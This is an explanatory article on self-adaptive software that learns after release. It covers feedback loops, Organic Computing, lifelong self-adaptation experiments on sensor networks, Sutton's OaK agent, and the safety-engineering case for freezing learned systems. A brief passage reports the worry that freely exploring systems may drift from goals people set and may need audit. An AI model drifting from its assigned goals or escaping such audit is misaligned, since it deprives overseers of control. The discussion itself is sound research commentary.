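# Merging design time and run time in self-adapting software: lifelong learning and the loss of human comprehension

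## What design time and run time are, and how self-adaptive software blurs them

Software engineers divide a program's life into two periods. Design time is the period before release, when people specify, build and test the system. Run time is when the released system is in use. For most software, developers make the decisions at design time, and the program carries them out at run time.

Self-adaptive software blurs the line between design time and run time. It monitors itself and its surroundings while in use and changes its own settings, models or structure to keep meeting its goals, so some decisions that developers used to make before release now come after it. The practice is common. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), a survey of 184 practitioners in 21 countries, gives cloud services that scale with demand and automated server management as typical uses. Engineers disagree about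 how far self-adaptation should go, especially in systems that learn, because a program that keeps redesigning itself may become something that nobody understands well enough to vouch for or repair.

### The traditional division

Take an invented web shop. Its one important requirement is that every page appears within half a second. A server copes with 200 page requests a second, the developers expect at most 800, and so they release the shop with four servers. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, write the reasoning behind such a release as a formula:

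S, D ⊨ R

S is the specification of the software, D is the set of assumptions about its surroundings, and R is the set of requirements. The symbol ⊨ means that R follows from S and D together. In the shop, S includes the four servers, D includes the ceiling of 800 requests a second, and R includes the half-second limit. If 1,000 requests a second arrive, D is false and R fails, even though the code has no mistakes.

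The argument can also fail because the code does not match its specification, or because R never captured what the users wanted. In every case, the traditional remedy Calinescu and colleagues describe is to send the software back to the developers, who rank and schedule the changes, revise the specification, design and code, test the result and release it again.

Baresi, Di Nitto and Ghezzi (2006), in *Toward Open-World Software*, connect this habit with the early "waterfall" processes, which followed a model Winston Royce proposed in 1970 and took projects through fixed stages from requirements to testing. They find that it rests on a closed-world assumption, which holds that the boundary between a system and its surroundings is known and does not move. Later methods relaxed this assumption a good deal. Agile teams release often, and object-oriented languages allow developers to replace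 certain parts of a program while it runs. But people still made each change, which takes time. If a sale triples the shop's traffic in ten minutes, customers will leave before developers can respond.

### The feedback loop and run-time models

A self-adaptive system has two parts. The managed system does the work that users care about; here it is the shop, with its catalogue and checkout. The managing system watches over it by means of a feedback loop. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, drew this loop as four functions around a shared store of knowledge, and the field now abbreviates it as MAPE-K:

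- **Monitor:** the managing system collects the request rate and the response times.
- **Analyse:** it compares them with the half-second goal and finds that four servers will not be enough.
- **Plan:** it selects a remedy, such as renting two more servers or switching off product recommendations.
- **Execute:** it carries the remedy out.
- **Knowledge:** all four functions draw on the shop's goals, the capacity of a server, the available remedies and the record of earlier changes.

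In *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still use the loop to organize their survey of what large language models could add, from reading log files in the monitoring step to drafting plans.

Part of the knowledge usually takes the form of a run-time model. *Models@run.time*, a review of 271 papers by Bencomo, Götz and Song, defines this as a representation of the system's own structure, behaviour or goals that is causally connected to the system. A change in either one changes the other. When one of the shop's servers fails, it disappears from the model, and when the managing system adds a server to the model, the shop gets a real one. An architecture diagram drawn by the developers has no such link, so it may be wrong within a week.

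Run-time models also change what engineers can analyse. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) points out that full assurance before release means reasoning about every possible state, with only estimates of quantities such as network delay. Once the system is in use, measured values replace the estimates, and the analysis can focus on the current state and a few nearby ones. The shop's managing system only has to check whether five servers are enough for tonight, rather than consider every combination of traffic and equipment.

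### Four depths of change

How much of its own design a system takes over depends on what the developers decided beforehand. They could build the web shop with any of four levels of control over its own design.

Developers can write a fixed rule that adds one server if the load stays above 80 per cent for five minutes. They choose the signal, the threshold and the response at design time. Only the decision to put a particular configuration into service at a particular moment moves to run time, and in an ordinary system a human operator would make that decision. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) describes roughly the same degree of adaptation in a network of battery-powered sensors with three levels of radio power. When interference is low and traffic is light, the managing system selects the minimum level and the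 batteries last five to eight years. When interference is heavy, it selects the maximum and they last one to three years. The engineers knew all three settings, and roughly what each could do, before the network went into service.

**A learned predictor chooses the number of servers.** The developers train a model on two years of the shop's logs to forecast traffic and set the server count to match. No person specified that the shop needs seven servers on a Friday evening in May. The model now chooses the count at run time, but training fixed its way of choosing before release, so the same inputs will produce the same count in the third year as in the first week. Developers can therefore still test the predictor that customers will get.

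**The predictor retrains itself on live data.** The shop now uses online learning, comparing each forecast with the traffic that arrived and adjusting the predictor accordingly. Under the fixed rule and the released predictor, the developers decided what the shop should assume about its customers and its own equipment. Online learning moves that decision to run time, so the same inputs may give six servers in March and nine in June.

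Developers allow this because their knowledge is limited. *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a web application that must respond within 500 milliseconds. A developer's rule switches off the search function when more than 1,000 people are using the site, but this isn't enough to meet the limit. A learner then tries other combinations of features at random, and on its sixth attempt it finds the only one that works, which keeps the search, drops the recommendations and cuts data logging to the minimum. Real users would have experienced all five earlier failures. Ten optional features give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, so a random search can involve many failed attempts.

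Metzger and colleagues speed up learning after release by using a document from design time, the developers' tree of features and the constraints between them. In experiments on four real-world systems, following the structure of the tree made learning 7.2 per cent faster on average than random search. The gain was 64.6 per cent when developers had changed the set of features and the learner took account of the differences between the old and new trees.

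**The system alters its own structure or goals.** The shop might separate its checkout from its catalogue and run the two on different machines, or install a component that no developer had selected. It might also relax the half-second goal for people who are only browsing so that it can keep meeting that goal for people who are paying. The first two changes move decisions about architecture to run time, and the last moves decisions about requirements. The shop still has to pass the old test after changing its structure, unless it also rewrites R, which defines the test.

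Most of this depth is still a proposal. Weyns and Andersson start from a system's operational domain, the requirements, constraints and context for which engineers built it. Ordinary self-adaptation stays within that domain. Anything outside it requires what they call evolution, which they say people still drive, even though tools have automated much of it. They sketch a system that would extend its own domain. When it detected a situation it was not built for, it would retreat to a safe state and search a catalogue of ready-made components, each with a machine-readable data sheet, for a configuration that can handle it. People would still specify the target whenever they wanted to add a goal. Weyns and Andersson call the architecture explorative and in parts speculative.

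### How the boundary faded

The idea grew out of a worry that computing systems were becoming too complicated for people to install, tune and maintain, which IBM set out in a manifesto in October 2001. Kephart and Chess, two IBM researchers, gave the fullest early statement of the company's answer, autonomic computing, in which administrators would state high-level objectives and the systems would manage themselves. The name comes from the part of the nervous system that regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. Kephart and Chess observed that designers were less and less able to anticipate how components would interact, and so were leaving those interactions to be dealt with at run time.

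They expected a gradual handover in which automation would first gather information for administrators, then advise them, and eventually make lower-level decisions by itself. They also warned that although self-management would greatly reduce the number of human errors, it would magnify the consequences of any error people made in stating the goals, and such errors would be very hard to trace.

Over the next decade, a programme for managing computers became a thesis about software engineering, which Baresi and Ghezzi (2010) stated in their title, *The Disappearing Boundary Between Development-time and Run-time*. In a talk, *The fading boundary between development time and run time*, Ghezzi argued that developers' tools for modelling and checking software must remain in use while it runs. The running system would maintain its models, infer changes in its surroundings by machine learning, update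 the models and use them to work out whether it still met its requirements. Ghezzi wanted dependability as much as flexibility, because nobody would have grounds to trust software that adapted at run time but was checked only during development.

In 2013, Andersson, Baresi and colleagues asked in *Software Engineering Processes for Self-Adaptive Systems* which engineering activities pass from people to the system. They call an activity off-line when people perform it outside the running system and on-line when the managing system performs it. Their example is a technique called Automatic Workarounds. Suppose a program has one operation that adds a single item to a list and another that adds several at once. If adding two items one after the other causes a failure, the managing system tries adding both together. If every equivalent sequence fails, it reports the failure to the developers.

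Diagnosis and repair have only partly moved to run time here, because the workaround masks the fault but leaves it in the code. Developers also have the new task of listing the equivalent sequences before release, and they must keep their list consistent with the copy that the running system uses. Andersson and colleagues add that a checking method fast enough to run on-line may be less accurate than its off-line counterpart. They want engineers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each move to run time.

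In *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems*, a research roadmap of the same year, de Lemos, Giese and colleagues describe a scale from a wholly off-line process to an almost wholly on-line one, and place practical systems somewhere between. People's role, in their phrase, shifts from operational to strategic. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) reports a survey of researchers in the field, in which 52 respondents, almost the whole sample, said uncertainty should be dealt with at both design time and run time. A common reason was that engineers should settle what they can beforehand and leave to run time only what they cannot yet know.

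### Adapting, learning in use and retraining

Arguments about self-adaptive systems often go wrong because people use "adaptive" for systems that need quite different precautions. With a fixed rule or a released predictor, the web shop adapts all day by adding and removing servers, but its knowledge stays the same. If it learns online, its knowledge also changes while customers are using it.

With periodic retraining, the developers might collect the latest logs every three months, train a new predictor, test it and release it. The shop adapts to its customers with some delay, but its learned part does not change between releases, so for this dispute it counts as a frozen system. Metzger and colleagues distinguish self-adaptation, in which the system modifies itself, from evolution, in which people modify it. By that test, retraining counts as evolution even if scripts do most of the work,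 provided that a person examines and approves the new version. If the scripts retrain and install a predictor every night and no one examines it, the shop is learning online in daily batches.

Language models make the line between design time and run time harder to see. Li and colleagues describe planners that summarise their successful experiences and store them as skills for later use. The model may be the one the developers released, but the knowledge in the loop grows with use, so the system as a whole keeps changing.

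All sides accept a rule that adds a server, but they disagree about changes to a system's knowledge, structure or goals after release, and they hold four main positions. Advocates of lifelong learning, including researchers in Organic Computing and lifelong self-adaptation, think a system should keep learning for as long as it is in use, even to do tasks its designers did not foresee. Advocates of freezing want every learned part to stay fixed between human-approved releases. A third, less strict group would allow changes after release if they stay within limits and pass checks that people approved in advance. A fourth group would let the tests and safety evidence change along with the system, using methods such as run-time verification to renew the case for trusting it.

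## The case for learning throughout a system's life

People who want a system to learn for as long as it is in use argue that designers have to guess before release what the system will meet, while the system can find out afterwards. They conclude that the design should stay open to revision and the system should do much of the revising itself. Engineers in Organic Computing, a largely German research effort, came to this view because they wanted large technical systems to cope with disturbances without constant attention. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial, error and reward), came to it by asking what intelligence requires.

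### What designers cannot foresee

German computer scientists coined the name Organic Computing at a workshop in November 2002, and the German Research Foundation funded a programme on it from 2005 to 2011. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, define an organic system as one that perceives its surroundings through sensors, acts on them, adapts to current conditions and keeps improving its own usefulness. They argue for building such systems on the grounds that the world changes too much for designers to anticipate the conditions of use, let alone the right reactions to them, and offer the motto "Move design-time decisions into runtime!"

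An organic system, they write, should return to an acceptable range of performance sooner than a conventional one after a disturbance, but it is a misconception that organic systems generally perform better. For example, a web shop that learns may do no better on an ordinary day than one with a well-tuned rule, but it should recover faster in the week when a competitor closes and all of that competitor's customers arrive.

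Weyns, Bäck and colleagues (2022) argue similarly in *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* that engineers may be unable to learn enough before release to make every design decision. They recommend "postponing design decisions until after deployment", when the missing knowledge becomes available. They also extend IBM's worry about administrators to developers, who they think will eventually be unable to keep up with updating complex systems. This worry is plausible, but they cite other researchers who share it rather than giving figures.

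### A world larger than any model of it

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, founders of the company Oak Lab, make a more general argument in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview. Their big world hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Javed points out that two systems of equal complexity cannot fully model each other. Every agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and Sutton thinks it should fit them to the part of the world it is in now. When it moves, or that part changes, it has to learn again. Sutton considers the phrase "continual learning" redundant because, in his view, all learning is continual.

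In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent is constrained whatever its capacity, because it is part of the environment it is trying to deal with. If they are right, building a bigger model would not remove the constraint. Earlier mathematical versions of the hypothesis imposed an explicit limit on the agent, which could look arbitrary. Theirs derives the limit from the agent's place within the environment.

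Sutton and Javed also argue that a system trained in a simulator would still need to learn in use. A simulator is a small program, so it can only contain a small world. Their interviewer objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation and had done well. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulation and to repair it whenever the cars behaved differently on real roads. Sutton added that a car would still meet something unexpected when it drove.

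In his answer, Javed concedes that people can keep the simulator, and with it the car, up to date if a company can afford the engineers. But he objects to the cost, because he doesn't want to confine AI to problems that justify hiring a large team. He gives the example of a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. An expert would first have to work out what training data such a drone needs, unless the drone could learn from its own flights.

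Sutton's proposed design for an agent of this kind is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". He wants designers to supply only general methods of learning, with nothing specific to any particular world, and wants everything else to come from experience at run time. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), which gives the abstract of his talk, every component learns continually, and each learned weight has its own rate of change, which the agent also learns. The agent builds up new concepts in five steps:

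1. It constructs a new feature, some aspect of its situation that it can recognise.
2. It sets itself the task of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option for doing so, meaning a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping.
4. It learns a model of what happens when it follows the option.
5. It uses the model to plan.

Sutton illustrates this with a baby who tries to get a toy to make the same sound again. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said that learning was not enough and that an agent must also be able to become more complex at run time (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, in the student newspaper The Tech, 2026). This goes well beyond a web shop that learns online, where the predictor adjusts its numbers but the developers chose what it predicts and from which data. An OaK agent would work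 out for itself what was worth predicting.

### From incomplete foresight to unsupervised learning

The engineers and Sutton agree that some decisions have to wait until after release, but that doesn't mean the system should make them alone. Suppose the web shop's developers failed to foresee the competitor's closure. They could retrain the predictor themselves the next morning, have it propose a new number of servers for an operator to accept or refuse, or let it retrain itself and act on the result. All three options deal with the closure, but only in the last does the system learn without human supervision.

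The argument that a system must learn unsupervised because designers cannot foresee everything needs two more premises. The first is that change comes faster than people can respond, or that there are too many systems, each in its own circumstances, for people to attend to them all. The second is that the mistakes a system makes while it learns do less harm than the delay of asking someone. These premises hold only for some systems. People have no time to approve changes in a radio network whose members move every second, but they have plenty at an insurer that revises its prices once a year.

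The big world hypothesis has a similar gap. An agent can be much smaller than the world and still be large enough to handle the part it works in, provided that part stays much the same. Engineers rely on this when they restrict a system to an operational domain. The hypothesis also counts somewhat against learning systems, because if the world is too big for any model, it is too big for the models a learning system would use to check its own changes.

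In 2017, Tomforde and other Organic Computing researchers wrote that neither full autonomy nor zero autonomy is desirable, and that the user must always keep ultimate control. But they also wrote that continuous feedback from users is "not an option" for the kind of learning their systems need, so a user could overrule such a system but not teach it. Whether a system can manage without a teacher is partly an empirical question, and the experiments below offer some evidence.

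### Organic Computing's layers

Tomforde, Hähner and Müller-Schloer (2013), in *Incremental Design of Organic Computing Systems*, name five activities that Organic Computing moves from design time to run time:

- Exploration. Traditional engineers try to map the possible situations beforehand, whereas an organic system explores its possible configurations as situations arise.
- Optimisation. The system keeps searching for better settings, with whatever computing power and time it can spare.
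- Validation. It checks candidate settings in a simulated sandbox, because trial and error on the live system would put bad or even illegal settings into service.
- Revision. An ordinary project freezes the design at some point and sends it into production. In an organic system every decision, including the high-level ones, stays open.
- Reconciling models. One model prescribes what the system should be and another describes what it currently is. When the two conflict, the system has to resolve or at least reduce the contradiction. Engineers do something similar when they alternate between working down from the goals and up from the parts, which is why the paper calls this "yo-yo design".

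Their architecture has four layers. Layer 0 is the ordinary productive system. Layer 1 monitors that system and chooses its settings using stored rules, each of which pairs a kind of situation with a configuration. It applies a rule that suits the present situation, observes the result and updates its estimate of how good the rule is. When the situation is new, Layer 2 searches for a suitable rule by generating candidate settings with an evolutionary algorithm and testing them in a simulator. It then passes the most promising to Layer 1. Layer 3 connects the system to its users, who set the goals, and to neighbouring systems.

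This separation answers a real objection to online learning. The learner that Metzger and colleagues described put its users through five failed configurations before it found one that worked. In the layered design, those failures would happen in the simulator. But this protection depends on a simulator that engineers build at design time, so Sutton's complaint about small simulated worlds applies to Organic Computing as well. Javed allows agents to learn in simulation, but only in models that they build from their own experience and can correct.

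Before release, people still have to decide what the system observes, which settings it may change, how it judges whether two situations are similar, how it scores its performance, how it validates new rules and how it cooperates with other systems. The choice of score matters most, because the system will keep adapting to raise it for as long as it runs.

Tomforde and colleagues call the transfer of decisions to the system "potentially dangerous" in some applications, so they do it in stages. Engineers first build the interfaces for observing and adjusting the system, without connecting anything to them. They then add the upper layers, which collect data for analysis. In the next stage, an assistance mode, the controller suggests actions and a user has to approve each one. In the supervised mode, the controller acts by itself but keeps a log, so that people can trace wrong decisions. In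 the final stage, the system runs unsupervised. The scheme includes no test for moving from one stage to the next, so the engineers have to judge when the log looks good enough.

The paper tests the design on a protocol for broadcasting messages among moving wireless devices. An engineer normally fixes such a protocol's settings once, including how long a device waits before passing a message on and how often it signals its presence to its neighbours. In the simulation, six devices moved at random within a square kilometre for seven hours. Five always used the standard settings. The sixth could change its own every second, based on the positions of its neighbours. It calculated its own score by dividing the number of messages it had received by the number it had forwarded. The results are averages over five runs.

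| How the sixth device chose its settings | Broadcasts delivered | Overhead messages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings throughout | 98.73% | 45,785 |
| Ready-made rules covering a random 10% of situations | 99.05% | 45,142 |
| Learning, starting with no rules | 99.15% | 44,625 |
| Learning, after three earlier runs | 99.41% | 43,406 |

The experienced learner reduced the overhead by 5.19 per cent, which is a good result given that only one device in six was adapting. Learning initially increased overhead for the device that started with no rules, which produced more than the standard settings did between the thirtieth and sixtieth minutes.

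The second row deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Using a ready-made set of rules and adding none of its own, the system achieved about three-quarters of the improvement in delivery, and a little over half of the reduction in overhead, of the device that learned from scratch. The experienced learner had also nearly finished learning, generating 139 new rules during the run against the beginner's 2,170. The obvious next test is to stop it from making new rules after its three practice runs and see whether anything gets worse. Without that test, the experiment supports adapting to circumstances, and learning before release, more clearly than it supports learning for life. It also measures average performance in a stable kind of environment, whereas Organic Computing's main promise is recovery from disturbances.

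### Lifelong self-adaptation

Danny Weyns and Omid Gheibi, software engineers who worked together at KU Leuven in Belgium, have tested systems in conditions that do change. Gheibi and Weyns (2022), in *Lifelong Self-Adaptation*, start with a self-adaptive system whose managing system already uses a learned model. Such a model handles the tasks its designers had in mind and can fail when the data begin to look different. They add a second learning layer above the managing system, which works in four steps:

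1. A knowledge manager keeps a record of every adaptation cycle: the conditions, the state of the learner and the action that the managing system took.
2. A task manager compares recent records with those of the tasks it already knows. If they differ significantly from all of them, it declares a new task.
3. A knowledge miner collects the stored records that belong to the task, and may ask a person to confirm some of them.
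4. A knowledge-based learner uses these records to tune and retrain the managing system's model, or to replace it with another kind of model, and installs the result.

A "task" here can be as small as predicting the same quantity under a new pattern of noise. The approach changes only the learned models and assumes the rest of the software can stay as it is.

The test system was DeltaIoT, a network that researchers on self-adaptation often use for experiments and the basis of Weyns and Andersson's battery-powered example. In this version, 15 sensors pass their readings from one to another until they reach a central gateway, and saving battery power means losing more packets. Every few minutes, the managing system chooses among 216 configurations, using a learned model to predict the packet loss and energy use of each. Gheibi and Weyns scored a configuration by its utility:

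U = 0.2 × p(energy) + 0.8 × p(packet loss)

Each p measures how satisfied the users are with that quality, so packet loss counts four times as much as energy.

The simulation covered 1,500 cycles, or ten days. In one version, strong interference started and stopped twice, as nearby heavy machinery might cause. The experiment compared five ways of choosing a configuration: an ideal selector that knew the true quality of every option, a model retrained in every cycle on all the data so far, an ordinary online learner, the same learner with the lifelong layer, and a version of the lifelong layer that could also switch to a second type of model.

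Without interference, all five did about equally well. With it, median packet loss rose from 5.25 to 8.84 per cent even for the ideal selector, and from 6.23 to 19.56 per cent for the ordinary online learner. Adding the lifelong layer kept the loss within 2.69 percentage points of the ideal, and the version with two types of model kept it within 1.18. The ordinary learner's utility was 12 per cent below the ideal, while that of the two lifelong versions was only 1 or 2 per cent below. The task manager identified 18 new tasks during the ten days, and no person intervened.

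The system that did badly also learned while in use, updating its model with each new observation, but it still lost a fifth of its packets. Learning in use was therefore not enough by itself. The benefit came from detecting that conditions had changed and choosing suitable data to retrain on.

Full retraining performed about as well as the lifelong layer. Gheibi and Weyns acknowledge this and base their case on computing time. Because the model was retrained on a growing body of data, after 6,500 cycles (about 43 days) retraining would no longer finish before the next decision was due. But few engineers would retrain on everything every ten minutes. They might retrain overnight, or use only the last month's data, and have someone check the new model before installing it. The experiment did not compare the lifelong layer with this kind of retraining, which is what an advocate of freezing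 would propose.

A second case in the same paper does include a model that never changed after training. A gas plant has to identify which gas it has produced from the readings of 16 chemical sensors, which slowly deteriorate. On three years of sensor data, the unchanging classifier was right 35 per cent of the time, one that retrained on each recent batch 77 per cent, and the same classifier with a lifelong layer 88 per cent. Here the system did have a tutor, an operator who periodically checked its labels. Whenever the lifelong layer detected a new task, the operator also checked the five readings it had classified with the least confidence.

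### When people have to say what they want

Gheibi and Weyns then studied a harder change in *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2024), using a network with 16 sensors and 1,296 possible configurations. The people responsible for the network group similar outcomes on a chart of packet loss against energy use and rank the groups by preference. The managing system looks for a configuration in the highest-ranked group available. Interference then shifts most configurations into parts of the chart that nobody has ranked.

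The lifelong layer checks for this every ten cycles. If more than a fifth of the outcomes fall outside the known groups, it fits new groups to them and shows these to an operator, who can redraw the boundaries and place the new groups in the ranking. In the main scenario, the shift came after 250 of 350 cycles. From then on, the system with operator feedback had a mean utility of 0.80, almost equal to the 0.81 of an ideal classifier. Without feedback, mean utility was 0.58, and packet loss was 38 per cent, compared with 18 per cent with feedback. An existing method with no lifelong layer scored 0.59, so the extra layer did not improve utility without the operator.

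The two researchers repeated the test in 24 scenarios, varying the preferences and the order in which the groups appeared. Mean utility was 0.79 with feedback and 0.68 without. In half of the six orders, every method did well and the operator made little difference. The researchers still conclude that "operator feedback is essential".

That conclusion follows partly from how the test was designed. The system without feedback could detect new groups but had no means of ranking them, so it had no basis for choosing among them. The operator was also simulated, by a program that ranked the groups in a fixed order of preference, such as low packet loss first and low energy use second, without the delays, fatigue or mistakes of a human operator. People had to supply that order, but if a fixed order was enough, the developers could have written it into the system before release, and no one would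 have had to be present while it ran.

The two DeltaIoT studies show that different unforeseen events require different kinds of information. When interference changed the relation between radio settings and packet loss, the system could learn the new relation from the data alone. When the available trade-offs changed, the system needed information about which of them people would prefer, which data about radio signals can't provide. Designers who leave a learning system unsupervised are assuming either that its surprises will be of the first kind or that they have already written down their preferences in enough detail. Both studies used simulations of one small network and were run by researchers who had invented the method. They are a fair test of the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often each kind of surprise occurs in practice.

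### Systems that extend their own domain

Lifelong self-adaptation retrains models inside software that people have written. Self-evolving computing, which Weyns also helped to propose, would let the system change the software itself. People would no longer take part in updating the system but would still produce components, set goals and give guidance. The system would therefore do part of its own engineering.

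Weyns and Andersson express the aim in terms of the operational domain. They treat a domain as a set of working points, each of which pairs a context with a level of usefulness that the system can provide there while meeting its requirements. Evolution adds a new region to the set:

domain after = domain before ∪ evolution target

The sensor network in the earlier example can send at most 30 packets a second. Its owners ask for up to 40, even with moderate interference, and that request is the evolution target. In the catalogue of components, called a "computing warehouse", the system finds a radio module rated for up to 50 packets a second over a wider range of interference. It adds the module to a model of its own architecture, tests that model in a sandbox until it has evidence that the target is met, and then installs the module. The union sign means that the new system must still do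 everything the old one did, so testing the new region alone is not enough.

Weyns and colleagues give a larger example, a future city whose traffic system relies on cameras. When the lenses get dirty, the system detects that its images have deteriorated. It finds a noise-removal program in the warehouse and tests arrangements in the sandbox until one works. Later, an operator enters a new goal of reducing traffic pollution. The system finds software for pollution sensors and, perhaps after a field worker has activated them, adds their readings to its data and begins to redirect cars.

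People still do a good deal of the work. Someone wrote the program that cleans up the pictures and put it in the warehouse, and someone decided that pollution mattered. The system takes over choosing a component, fitting it in and testing it, which is a large part of software maintenance but not the part that requires foresight. The warehouse will contain a component only if someone anticipated the need for it. The original argument was that a system's designers cannot foresee everything, and this proposal partly shifts the task of foresight to the people who write components.

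The warehouses are still an idea. Weyns and Andersson list what is missing, including a shared language for data sheets, better ways to detect conditions outside the domain, and a way to change the managed and managing systems together. They also point out that in many practical systems nobody knows exactly where the boundaries of the domain lie. This makes it hard for a system to detect that it has left its domain.

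### How ready the technology is

A sceptic might accept all these arguments but object that nobody knows how to build a system that learns throughout its life. Some of the best support for this objection comes from advocates of autonomous learning. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) complain that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once released. Human experts do the learning for them by collecting data, choosing training methods and rebuilding the model when the world changes. They argue that a larger training set will not solve this, because real life always contains rare cases and keeps changing.

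Their remedy has three parts. System A learns by observation, System B learns by acting, and System M decides which of these to do and what data to use, which engineers now decide. Building all three together would mean imitating both evolution and childhood. An agent would live and learn in a simulated environment (the inner loop), and an optimiser would adjust the agent's starting design according to how its whole life had gone (the outer loop). Each life yields one data point, and the outer loop may need millions. The researchers think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are "probably decades away".

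Others expected faster progress. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* collects predictions from 2025. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever regarded continual learning as a major obstacle.

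One difficulty is that a neural network tends to lose old knowledge when it learns something new. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this forgetting is "totally curable". He proposes letting each weight change at its own speed, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives, and continually adding randomly initialised units so that the network keeps its ability to learn. He hopes to have this working well in the next couple of years. Javed doubts that anyone could simply apply the method to an existing language model, since the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. The Tech reported that in his May 2026 lecture, Sutton acknowledged that reliable continual learning did not yet exist and gave this as the main reason he could not show OaK working on a large scale.

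As of late 2026, continual learning works in narrow settings, and general-purpose models mostly do without it. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used five years of records on 25 product configurations from the engineering company Bosch and found that it cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with other methods. Manufacturers can buy it in a limited form, such as the machine-vision feature described in Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026). Javed gives an example from language models, the code editor Cursor, which pools data from many users and then changes the weights of its completion model in a single update. He counts this as continual learning but thinks it inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model something particular has to compete with everyone else. If a person approves each update, it also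 counts in this dispute as a frozen system with frequent releases. None of these examples is the general solution that Douglas expected.

General-purpose models may also reach much the same result in another way. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel explains why some people think changing the weights may be unnecessary. A new employee often needs six months to become useful. If a model could keep six months of work in its context (the text it can consult while answering), it would benefit from that experience without any change to its weights. Sutton would not call this learning, but the difference matters less to anyone who has to vouch for the system, because its behaviour in June would still depend on what had happened to it since January.

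The estimate of "decades" therefore weakens only part of the case for lifelong learning, because it applies to a machine that could learn almost anything, as a child does. Most of the self-adaptive systems that engineers want to build are closer to DeltaIoT, whose managing system only had to predict the packet loss and energy use of a few hundred configurations and did so on an ordinary desktop computer.

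Better technology would also leave the problem of control unsolved, and might make it worse. Dupoux and colleagues warn that the more freely a system explores, the harder it is to guarantee that it still pursues the goals people gave it. They suggest that people may need to audit System M and be able to constrain it. Sutton sees a related difficulty in keeping a system's knowledge correct. He says a language model's knowledge stays correct because people checked it during training and then froze it. His greatest ambition for OaK is a mind that can keep its own knowledge coherent without people.

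## The case for freezing a system before release

Safety engineers would call freezing language models ordinary good practice, though Sutton regards it as a limitation. They can accept that a learning system might perform better most of the time, but they object that it has changed since people examined it and vouched for it.

### Evidence about one version

The argument has five steps:

1. Engineers test and review one identified version of a system, with particular code, learned weights and settings.
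2. The results are evidence about how that version behaves.
3. Learning changes the weights or settings, so the system in service becomes a different version.
4. Results from the old version count as evidence about the new one only if there is some reason to believe that the change left the tested behaviour intact.
5. Without such a reason, nobody has grounds to vouch for the system in service, even if it has in fact improved.

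Step 3 is hard to dispute. *Testing Autonomous Systems*, a 2020 book chapter, quotes much the same point, that learning alters a system's structure, so the original design no longer determines how it behaves. Step 4 is more contentious. Suppose the web shop's predictor passed tests on 500 past days before release, then adjusted itself every ten minutes through March, April and May. By 1 June it has changed more than 13,000 times. It would probably still pass most of the 500 tests, so it seems too strong to claim that the original results no longer count as evidence at all.

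A safety engineer can accept this and still ask what evidence supports the "probably". The developers could run the 500 tests again after each change. They could prove that no update will push the number of servers below a safe minimum. Or they could show that each change is small and that small changes have small effects, although this is difficult for neural networks, which tend to lose old knowledge as they learn. Any of these would let some of the evidence for the old version apply to the new one. Advocates of freezing can accept that such methods may be possible, but they hold that people should treat the changed version as untested until someone supplies one.

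Ordinary software raises the same problem whenever a developer edits a line of code. Developers usually work out which requirements the line serves and repeat the tests for those. This depends on a record that connects each piece of code to its purpose. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), machine learning breaks that connection, because a large neural network may contain thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic that engineers cannot trace to any higher-level requirement. So when the weights change, nobody can tell which of the 500 tests are now in doubt, and it is safest to assume that all of them are.

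### Configuration control, traceability and repeatability

Safety engineers rely on three practices to tie evidence to a specific version of a system. Learning during use makes all three harder, to different degrees.

Configuration control means knowing exactly which version of every part is in service, who approved it and how to reproduce it. In a 2026 paper, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, points out that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it, so the record for a learned system has to include those as well as the program. Before release, the training data are a fixed collection that developers can store and label. With online learning, they grow to include every input the system has received since, in order. Copies of the system also diverge. If the shop opens branches in 50 countries and each predictor learns from its own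 customers, there will be 50 versions by the first evening, and developers will learn little about the other 49 from a fault in one.

Saving a copy after every change would at least identify each version, and copies of a small predictor would take little storage. But somebody has to approve the versions, and no one can examine 13,000 of them in three months.

Traceability, the record that connects requirements to the parts that fulfil them, is a weaker argument for freezing than it first appears, because the FAA's complaint about untraceable weights applies to frozen networks as much as to learning ones. Freezing only keeps the weights fixed while engineers test the network from outside. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the learned component, followed by further tests of the system and the whole aircraft. It also warns that engineers may be unable to identify the anomalous behaviour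 that a failure analysis is supposed to list. A frozen network can therefore contain a dangerous response that nobody thought to test for and that remains undiscovered until some input triggers it.

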